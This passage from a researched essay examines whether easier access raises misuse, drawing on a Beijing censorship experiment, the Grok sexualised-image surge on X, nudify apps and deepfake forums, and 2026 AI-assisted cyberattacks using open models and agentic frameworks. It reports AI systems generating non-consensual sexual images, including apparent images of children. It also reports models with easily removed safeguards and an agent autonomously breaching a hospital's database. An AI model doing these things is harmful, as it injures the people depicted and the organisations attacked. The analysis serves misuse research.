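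The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

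The students who had received both the tool and the encouragement kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the rest of the experiment, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than those who had received only the tool, counting people who never activated it as zero. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. The encouraged students read more in weeks when the paper carried more stories that Chinese media left out. After 18 months, 23 per cent of them paid to renew the tool, and 52 per cent either renewed or planned to buy a different one. Nearly 21 per cent of the students who had received only the tool intended to keep their access.

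Most of this additional reading looks like generated demand. A student who used the tool every day for Google could already have read the *New York Times* with one more click if she had wanted to. After the quizzes, students rated foreign news as more informative and more trustworthy. Chen and Yang infer that students had underestimated its value until they tried it, though habit could also have kept them reading. They acknowledge that some students may have put off setting up the tool. For those students, the quizzes would have released latent demand by getting them past a small obstacle.

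When the experiment began, students could also already get round the filters for between nothing and $25 a month, and the 331 existing users had done so. These users were willing to pay 70 per cent more for uncensored access than the other students were, so those who most wanted access had largely obtained it before the free tool arrived.

New restrictions can also create demand. Chen and Yang cite work by Hobbs and Roberts on China's sudden blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Many users got a circumvention tool to reach Instagram again, then used it to visit other blocked sites for the first time. When some of the Beijing students noticed in April 2016 that the filters had blocked *The Economist*, they spent more time reading it.

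Reading a newspaper harms nobody, and no ethics board would let researchers pay students to try fraud. The students were also unusually well educated, and about a quarter of participants dropped out before the final survey. Curiosity about foreign news may be much easier to prompt than a wish to hurt someone, because most people have moral objections only to the latter. But a study of misuse would need to measure, as this one did, both what people do when they merely receive access and what they do after somebody shows them a reason to use it. Outside an experiment, that reason might come from a friend, a seller or a widely shared video.

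### Impulse, substitutes and remaining barriers

Access seems to matter most when the wish to act is brief. Someone in a crisis, or a shopper tempted to pocket something, may never act if the moment passes, so a small obstacle such as an hour's delay can have a large effect. The same delay matters little when the act is planned. The dismissed bookkeeper might use a capable attack tool on the evening she lost her job if it were already on her laptop, but her anger might fade if she first had to spend two weeks learning how to run one. The stranger who wants a ransom would spend the two weeks, because he would still want the money just as much afterward.

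Adding or removing a source of access has less effect when people have a close substitute. A new source of guns adds less crime where stolen guns are plentiful, and closing that source prevents less. In Beijing, the substitute was the ordinary Chinese internet, which most students found good enough for news. Whether something is a close substitute depends on the person. A gun kit adds little for an adult with a clean record, who can buy a gun in a shop, but it may be the only way a 16-year-old can get one.

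Several barriers together can hide how much each one matters. In Beijing, students who received only the tool read almost no foreign news. Students who received only the encouragement could not open the blocked sites, and their opinions of the media matched those of students who received nothing. Only the combination had a lasting effect. A researcher who had tested each separately would have concluded that neither affected news reading. In the misuse formula, the tool raises the share who act, s(C), and the encouragement raises the number who wish to, N. Because the formula multiplies them, raising one does little while the other is close to zero.

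For the same reason, a model release that causes no extra misuse doesn't prove that the latent pool is small, since another barrier may still be preventing misuse. Gun kits removed two barriers at once, because buyers didn't need a background check or most of the skill it takes to make a gun from scratch. That may help explain why the kits spread so fast.

### Cases that became famous because they worked

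People remember and cite the cases in which access made a large difference, so well-known examples probably exaggerate its usual effect. The gas story is usually told about England and Wales, but Scotland and the Netherlands also made their gas less toxic, and their suicide rates seemed to respond less. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, concluded that suicides by other methods happened to rise there at the same time and hid the benefit. Crombie's *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland* lends this some support, because differences in gas suicides did not explain why Scotland's overall rate overtook that of England and Wales. But a sceptic could interpret the same rise in suicides by other methods as displacement, and national totals can't settle which interpretation is right.

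The crime-prevention reviews have a similar weakness. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* states that Guerette and Bowers began with more than 200 evaluations, only 102 of which looked for displacement or diffusion. Police forces also have little reason to publish evaluations of failed schemes. Gun kits attracted attention because the counts were climbing, whereas a product that criminals ignored would have produced no counts to study.

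To avoid this bias, researchers would have to list changes in access before knowing their results and then follow all of them. The Beijing experiment comes closest, since Chen and Yang assigned students at random and registered the main outcome categories in advance. They also published the finding that free access alone had almost no effect on students' reading of foreign news.

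## When access was the main barrier: AI-made sexual images

Of all kinds of AI misuse, access has changed most visibly for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. People wanted to make such images before AI existed, and over a few decades the work involved shrank from hours of skilled editing to a one-line request on a social network. If easier access increases any kind of AI misuse, it should increase this one.

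### How the cost fell

People have made fake sexual pictures since at least the days of darkroom composites, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recount in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Photoshop and similar programs later made the darkroom unnecessary, but the maker still needed skill and patience, and every new picture took about as much work as the last.

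By 2018, hobbyists were using face-swapping software, which automated much of the work of editing one person's face onto another's body. The software was still hard to use. Cui, Wu and Zhang write in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) that only a few skilled people could produce such material, and that they mainly targeted female celebrities. Researchers counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for this material until it closed in May 2025. Anyone else could pay for a custom video, so the barrier for most people was now the price.

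Open image models arrived in 2022 with the release of Stable Diffusion. People could run it on their own computers, where no developer refused or monitored their requests. It was poor at depicting a particular private person, but users soon overcame this with small add-on files that adjust the model to reproduce one person's appearance. Making a file may take only about 20 photographs, and other people can then download it instead of making their own. Celebrities were still the easiest targets because so many pictures of them are online.

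"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. They require no technical skill, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as 6 cents an image. Because one photograph is enough, users can now target a classmate as easily as an actress. But they still have to find an app and, in most cases, pay.

In late December 2025, even those obstacles disappeared for fake pictures of women in bikinis. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit a woman's photograph this way, and Grok would post the result publicly. It usually refused to produce full nudity.

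| Method | What the user still needed | Barrier that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-editing software | Skill and hours of work | Darkroom equipment |
| Face-swapping programs | Technical skill and many pictures | Most of the hand editing |
| Open models with add-on files | A suitable computer and some setting up | Refusals, monitoring and, for ready-made files, the work of adapting the model |
| Nudify apps | One photograph and usually a small payment | Technical skill and the need for many pictures |
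| Grok's replies on X | One sentence | Payment and the search for a tool |

### Counting files and reports

Researchers can't count the pictures people make on their own computers, but they can count downloads of the models used to make them. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model variant that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" on a large site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, four-fifths of them small add-on files. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and December 2024, an average of about 430 times each. In a separate, hand-checked set of 2,083 variants for depicting real people, 96 per cent targeted women.

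These figures measure access better than harm, because one person may use a file to make thousands of sexual pictures and another may never open it. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants were also tagged "sexy", and only 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude". But the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to leave such tags off. The search also missed anything people shared privately.

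Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the open model Flux came out. Flux produced better pictures and was cheaper to adapt. By December, 44 per cent of the site's add-on files for Flux were for depicting real people. The timing suggests that the release led to more of these files, but some of the increase was probably diverted demand. For example, a creator who already had a file for a particular singer might have made a new one for the better model.

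Counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material come mainly from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to search for and assess such material. The foundation's analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. The growth rate depends heavily on what they count. The table combines that report with a foundation press release, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

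| AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports that contained any | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

If the videos are part of the combined total, the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video once the tools could produce it, in which case part of the large rise in videos was diverted demand. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of every kind, so the 491 reports containing AI-made material were roughly one in 635.

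The true share is probably higher. Analysts record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata shows that it is, so as fakes improve, more of them will be mistaken for photographs. The foundation also cannot see what people keep on their own machines or exchange over encrypted networks.

A British service lets children report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports in the first six months of 2026 about images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may not have involved AI, and reports may have risen partly because more children learned of the service.

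Most cases never reach any such service. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports since 2023 of pupils making sexual images of classmates in nearly 90 schools in 28 countries, with at least 600 identified victims. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study by UNICEF and two partner organisations, which estimated that at least 1.2 million children in just 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

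### Eleven days of Grok

Grok could alter photographs in this way well before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 news story about Grok removing women's clothes in public replies on X. On 29 December, according to an article republished by Newswav, X presented users with a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

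Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) provide the clearest before-and-after measurement in their New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Using data from a company that collects posts on X, they counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, an increase of about fourteenfold.

Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. They used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They did not classify the images from the earlier nine days, but 1.8 million is almost six times the total for that period,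 even if every one of those images was sexual.

The widely reported figure of three million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. The analysis also found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338.

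The sample is large enough that sampling error is small. If the images were classified correctly, the margin of error on the three million is about 30,000, and the figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, because the center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include Musk's picture of himself and one that a woman requested of herself. The three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower.

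A third sample gave similar results. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's public account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. The following week X said that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. The public count therefore measures only the fall in visible abuse, and some users may have just switched to the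 app or website.

### Wishes that people already had

Customers paid for custom videos on MrDeepfakes, and the forum seller mentioned earlier charged $1 for a nude image. Presumably other people wanted such pictures but thought the price too high.

Unanswered requests for images are more direct evidence of latent demand. Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from a request board on a large anonymous forum between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Typically, someone posts a photograph of a woman and asks for a sexual version, which another user with the right tools may make. Software identified 16,876 requests and matched 22.6 per cent of them to a reply showing the same person. About 13,000 apparently went unanswered, though the software relied on recognising faces and probably missed some replies.

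The board resembles a crowded road, because a few dozen active makers can handle only so many requests. People's willingness to wait is puzzling, since an app would make the picture for a few cents with no queue. They may be reluctant to pay or to leave a payment record, they may want better pictures, or they may enjoy involving an audience. If obstacles this small still hold back thousands of people, there must be many more who would act if access became slightly easier.

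Three-quarters of the requests were for people who were not celebrities. Such people were also the targets of 56 per cent of the images and videos on the board, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Cui and colleagues attribute the change partly to one photograph now being enough to make one. On that view, many users had long wanted pictures of people they knew but could not make them. But MrDeepfakes, a main subject of the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, so the earlier figure is little evidence of whom its users would have chosen.

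Medeiros and colleagues studied how newcomers on such forums learn to make images themselves, using 282,154 comments from June to November 2025. They linked 56.3 per cent of newcomers' moves into creating images with users who teach others by writing guides, recommending files and solving technical problems. Someone who asks for lessons already wants to make the images, so teaching mostly releases latent demand. But some of these newcomers would probably have learned without a teacher.

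The speed of the Grok surge also suggests that many users were already inclined to make such images. Millions appeared within days, too quickly for a gradual change in attitudes to explain. But a joke can spread that fast, and people who joined in may not have wanted to make such images the day before.

### Wishes that came from the tools and their users

Conger and colleagues date the surge of interest in Grok's image editing to 31 December, the day of Musk's posts. X had introduced the new feature two days earlier, and users had been able to get Grok to undress women in photos since at least May. Access by itself seems to have had a limited effect until Musk, who owns X, showed its users what Grok could do. Similarly, free access in Beijing did little to increase news reading until somebody gave the students a reason to look.

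However, publicity can release latent demand or generate new demand. One man may have wanted such a picture for years, held back only by not knowing that Grok would make one until he saw Musk's post. Another may have had no such wish until he saw thousands of people doing it openly and apparently for fun. The count for New Year's Day would record both men's requests in the same way.

Advertising raises the same difficulty. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudify apps on six Reddit forums, and cited an investigation that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour, or a girl they knew, without clothes. A seller who posts this hopes to reach people who weren't searching for an app. Some of them will already have had the thought, and others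 will have it because of the advertisement.

On the request board, makers influence what other people ask for. Cui and colleagues identified 61 active makers, who posted about a fifth of all the sexual fakes. The most prolific posted 780, and requests peaked whenever this user opened a new thread. This is partly because requests are more likely to succeed when a maker is present, which would draw out latent demand. But some makers accept only requests for images of people the requester knows personally, or favour requests that give the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. A user who came for a fake of a singer may end up requesting one of a colleague, and the maker has then helped create the demand for an image that harms her.

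Imitation is most plausible in schools. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a British survey in which 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In one Spanish case, 11 boys had made or circulated such images of 20 girls. In South Korea in 2024, organised groups on a messaging app spread deepfakes of victims from more than 200 schools and universities, and over 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. Pupils in other schools could use the same kinds of apps, so if only private wishes and access mattered, one would expect scattered individual offenders rather than groups of classmates. But imitation is hard to separate from access, because a boy who shows his friends an app both sets an example and makes the app easier for them to find.

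Norms may weaken as such images become common. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite surveys in which people overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing them, although some were more lenient about viewing them. Cui and colleagues argue that making such images comes to seem normal on an anonymous, barely moderated forum where hardly anyone objects. This is plausible, but people who already think making them is acceptable are also more likely to join such a forum. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to tell whether the forum changed their minds.

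Thousands of people have asked for nude pictures of acquaintances and waited for them, which is evidence of sizeable latent demand. In the Grok episode, generated demand was probably large too, because a similar ability had existed for a long time without a surge. Neither can yet be expressed as a share of the total.

### Separating the two

An experiment could in principle separate them. In a hypothetical example, a social network gives a photo-editing feature to three random groups of 100,000 users each.

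| What the group receives | Users who make a sexual edit of someone else |
|---|---|
| The feature, without any announcement | 20 |
| The feature and a neutral notice about it | 50 |
| The feature, the notice and other users' sexual edits in their feeds | 200 |

Twenty people per 100,000 find the feature and misuse it unprompted. Another 30 misuse it once they learn from a notice that it exists. The notice gives them no new reason to want such a picture, so their demand was also latent. The remaining 150 act only after seeing examples, so their demand looks generated. This count would slightly overstate generated demand, because people can also learn from an example about a use that the notice did not mention.

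No network could defend running this experiment on real victims, but researchers might be able to approximate it with X's records, which should show when each user first saw one of these images and first requested one. They could then compare users who were online when the images spread with users of similar habits who happened to be offline. Operators of nudify apps may likewise know whether a customer came from a search engine or an advertisement, and a customer who searched for such a tool wanted it before seeing the site.

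After 14 January, people with a lasting wish to make these images would have moved to Grok's app, a nudify app or an open model, while most of those who had joined in a craze would have stopped. Weekly traffic to such apps before and after the restrictions would give a rough idea of the size of each group. Confidential surveys like those described earlier would give the best evidence, had they asked the same people before the feature arrived and again afterwards.

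### Why other misuse may respond less

Making a sexual image takes one step. The user needs no materials or accomplices, and no longer needs skill. The attempt nearly always works, so the chance of success p in the misuse formula is close to one, and almost every additional attempt produces a harmful image. The motives are also common. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list money, curiosity, power, revenge and the desire to demean or silence someone. Far fewer people want to shut down a hospital's computers, and those who do must complete many steps that can fail.

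Most people who make these images also seem to expect no punishment. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about the relevant laws and were unconcerned. The US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked weekly activity on three other forums around these events. They compared each forum's sections for faked images with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the bill. Sharing and requests rose above the control on all three forums. The rise had begun earlier on one forum, and some of the activity had probably moved from MrDeepfakes, but there was no sign that the prospect of a federal law had deterred people.

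People who fear arrest were more cautious. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw users of dark-web child abuse forums warn one another against Grok and other hosted tools because the companies could trace them. Some forums banned members who tried such tools. In January 2026 one offender shared 16 images on these forums and attributed them to Grok, and the analysts judged that three were illegal. But most users seemed unwilling to take the risk and preferred open-weight models, even while Grok was producing sexualised images for anyone who asked.

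## When labour was the barrier: cyberattacks and the open models of 2026

By the end of 2025, criminals had had three years to use AI chatbots, and anyone could open a chatbot account or download an open model. Yet few criminals seemed to have done much with them. Hughes and his co-authors had found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with AI attack tools, and people on the fraud forums that Sundriyal and colleagues studied hardly mentioned AI.

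Use may have been low because few people wanted to carry out more attacks than they already did. Or users may still have had to do too much of the work themselves, so that the models of 2025 did little to ease the shortage of skilled labour that, according to Murphy and Stone, had limited attacks.

In 2026 models began to do the work of cyberattacks themselves. In April one company restricted such a model to trusted defenders, and less than five months later another company released a comparable one openly. If labour had been what limited attacks, they should then have risen. These events are an untidy natural experiment, because much else changed in the same months.

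### From a restricted model to a free one

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder get into a program or make it misbehave. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Later that month, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet repaired.

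Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its ability to work as an agent, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI's tests were less favourable, putting the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

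GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only chosen security partners could use the model. The weights came out around 28 August, when the two weeks ended, since Lambert wrote on 6 October that they had been available for over a month.

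According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But the company acknowledged at the launch that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the cyber ability emergent and says it "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai must have expected some cyber ability, because Axios reports that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. A well-funded group could in principle have begun similar training in June, using the weights Z.ai had already published.

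### How capable the free model was

On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a direct comparison in which the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, a gap that small could easily be chance.

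Since a single exploit is only part of an attack, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that each required several dependent steps in a simulated network. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once each and failed the other ten every time, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data.

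Irregular found a reason to discount some of the higher scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw that nobody has noticed. The same memory could still help an attacker if the target runs an outdated version of a program and the model has seen the repaired one.

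These tests measured what the model can do when no working security team is defending against it. They show that a barrier fell at the end of August, but not that anybody took advantage of that.

### Lambert's "fine"

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview seem dangerous in April, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, security incidents would have increased, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than through a sudden jump.

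Lambert was responding to alarming predictions. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected "chaos", because attackers would suddenly have previously unknown flaws to exploit in almost all software. Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community had never collectively forecast a catastrophe. Anthropic had said in April that the fallout "could be severe", which a moderate rise in attacks would not contradict.

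Wording aside, his argument uses the weeks after GLM-5.3's release to judge what a leak in April would have done, but by late August defenders had already had almost five months to find and fix flaws using Mythos Preview. Attackers with the same model in April would have found more unfixed flaws, so even if little harm occurred in September, a leak in April could still have been very damaging.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". The vulnerabilities included one named PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. He thought the word suited readers who already expected a hard period but understated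 the trouble to everyone else.

This was a partial retreat, based on mixed evidence. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, often a defender with a fix ready, so a surge in disclosures is not itself a rise in attacks, though it can precede one. Lambert also mentioned more reported hacks, including a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he noted that cryptocurrency companies have always suffered large thefts. He saw reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Fixes can also cause damage. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes American policymakers' worries about outages that seem to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

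### What the agencies saw in the autumn

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, launched its annual review on 3 November. As Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), large suppliers were by then fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that the country faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

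Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and the effects ranged from outages to intruders taking over systems.

The two statements look hard to reconcile, since a rise that began in September was already two months old on 3 November. One possible explanation is that the annual review covers the year to 31 August, and victims may need weeks to discover, investigate and report a break-in. The statements also differ in subject, since officials on 3 November were comparing exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the later statement concerned attacks that used old weaknesses the victims should have fixed long before. AI-assisted attacks could also have increased without changing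 the total if demand was diverted, with attackers using AI for break-ins they would previously have done by hand.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

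This jump is too large to be ordinary variation, but one attack can produce many reports. If an intruder breaks into a company that stores customer records for 300 shops, and each shop reports the loss, that single attack produces 300 reports. To count the separate attacks behind the 830 reports, an analyst would have to group them by the system the intruder entered.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Three governments recorded more attacks or breaches in the same autumn. Their reports were not fully independent, because Western agencies share intelligence and one agency's alert prompts others to look for the same thing. Still, the British impression, the Japanese count and the American warning are unlikely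 to all result from a change in one country's record-keeping.

### What else changed that summer

The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and persistence to the combination of "agentic offensive frameworks" and a supply of models. The frameworks are programs that let a language model operate ordinary hacking tools, keep track of what it has tried and choose its next step. Security teams built them for authorised test attacks. The models were either "cheap, capable open models" or hosted models reached through illegally resold access.

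The agency said the framework attracting the most attention was Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. A framework isn't tied to one model, so its owner can switch to a better model without changing anything else.

This makes it difficult to credit the rise to any single release. Imagine the number of attacks a month under four conditions, with invented figures:

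| | Older models only | Capable open model released |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 100 | 110 |
| Framework available | 120 | 200 |

The release adds 10 attacks without a framework and 80 with one. The framework adds 20 attacks without the model and 90 with it. Both estimates of the release's effect are correct for their circumstances, but the full increase of 100 cannot be divided neatly between the two causes. The Beijing students' case was similar, since neither the tool nor the encouragement did much without the other.

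Some attackers did not need the newest model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that many groups were getting good enough results from older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Johnson adds that with a well-built framework, skilled users can turn even these models into powerful tools. In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, before its weights were available, researchers reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

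There were other new models besides GLM-5.3. CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, and Moonshot AI promised to release the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast episode with Florian Brand, discusses companies that sell online access to open models with the refusals already removed. Their customers need neither a powerful computer nor the skill to alter a model.

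Illegal resale also complicates the comparison. A person who buys stolen or resold access to a closed model gets a more capable system than any open one, and their use appears in the developer's records under somebody else's account. Attacks made this way count as AI-assisted, but an estimate of GLM-5.3's marginal risk would have to exclude them because they would have happened even if Z.ai had never published anything.

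### Noisy attackers and alert defenders

People can also notice more attacks even if the number of attacks has not risen. According to the NCSC, attacks run by these frameworks are noisy because the software rapidly tries everything a target has exposed to the internet. This makes them easy to detect, at least until somebody designs a framework for stealth.

Suppose that attackers carry out 100 attacks a month by hand and defenders notice 40 per cent of them. Half of the attackers then switch to a noisy framework, and defenders notice 80 per cent of the attacks made with it.

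| | Attacks | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Before: all by hand | 100 | 40 |
| After: by hand | 50 | 20 |
| After: with a framework | 50 | 40 |

Defenders now see 60 attacks instead of 40, and two-thirds of the 60 involve AI, even though nobody is attacking more often.

Defenders had also begun to look harder for intrusions. In June the Five Eyes alliance, which joins the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Companies that were patching thousands of flaws had a reason to inspect their systems, and some presumably found intruders who had been there for a while. An investigator who has just read an alert about Artex is more likely to recognise its traces, and to describe an attack as "AI-assisted" when a year earlier they would not have mentioned AI.

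These effects could explain a good part of a "marked rise", since the phrase doesn't specify the size of the increase. They are less convincing for Japan, where better detection would have to multiply the number of breaches noticed almost eightfold in about half a year. Organisations that miss an intrusion will also often learn of the theft when their customer data turns up for sale.

### New attackers or busier ones

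The NCSC added that the hacking tools these agents operate give a typical attacker no new capability, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. It also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because an experienced attacker could already carry out each step by hand, and a framework mainly saves labour. It works faster, searches more thoroughly, learns at once from its failures and costs little to run.

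In the misuse formula, that saving can raise both *a*, the attempts each attacker makes, and *s*(*C*), the share of would-be attackers who act. A criminal who could handle five victims a month may take on fifty, and a person who lacked the skill may attack for the first time. Attacks by a thousand criminals could double because each works twice as fast or because a thousand newcomers join them at the old pace.

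Most of the direct evidence concerns established attackers. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and the FBI's alert mentions state-sponsored groups, which already had skilled staff. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but considers it unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. On the criminal forums, beginners were still complaining of poor results in July, a month after GLM-5.2 was released.

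But a security company is bound to know more about groups it already follows. Analysts might never name a newcomer who attacks two small firms and then stops. The tools also make attackers harder to count. Analysts have traditionally recognised a group by its malicious software, and some told Johnson that hackers now increasingly have new software built for each attack. Analysts could then mistake one busy group for ten, or mistake fifty unconnected people for one group if they all run Artex and leave the same traces.

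One case suggests that an attack may require little skill. An intruder chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in. According to Loui, the instructions were rudimentary and did not tell the agent which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited an SQL injection vulnerability, a common flaw in which an application passes an intruder's input to its database as a command. A beginner could have given instructions like these, but the intruder may have been an expert in a hurry, and somebody had to choose or assemble the framework first.

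For now, the better-supported explanation for most of the rise is that each attacker is doing more work. The simulated experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted in 2025 did not expect this, partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Repeated attempts do increase that risk, but it deters only attackers who have reason to fear being detected.

GLM-5.3 and a framework might cut the bookkeeper's work to an evening, but she has good reason to fear being caught, because the software would set off alarms on the network of a firm that had just dismissed her. The stranger abroad hardly minds being noticed if the police can't reach him, and he can use the same software against a hundred firms on the same night.

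More attempts do not lead to proportionally more successful attacks. The NCSC thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so well-run organisations may face many more attempts but suffer few additional break-ins. The extra harm would fall mostly on organisations that have neglected their systems.

### Reading the delay

If a release causes attacks, they should begin after it, and the length of the gap can help show who carries them out. The gap is hard to measure because the evidence appeared long after the events. The table counts days from 28 August, the approximate date of GLM-5.3's open release.

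| Evidence | When the events took place | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
| Lambert finds little sign of change | Days 0–39 | Day 39 |
| Japan's 830 breach reports | Days 34–49 | November |
| NCSC: no matching rise in exploitation yet | Up to about day 67 | Day 67 |
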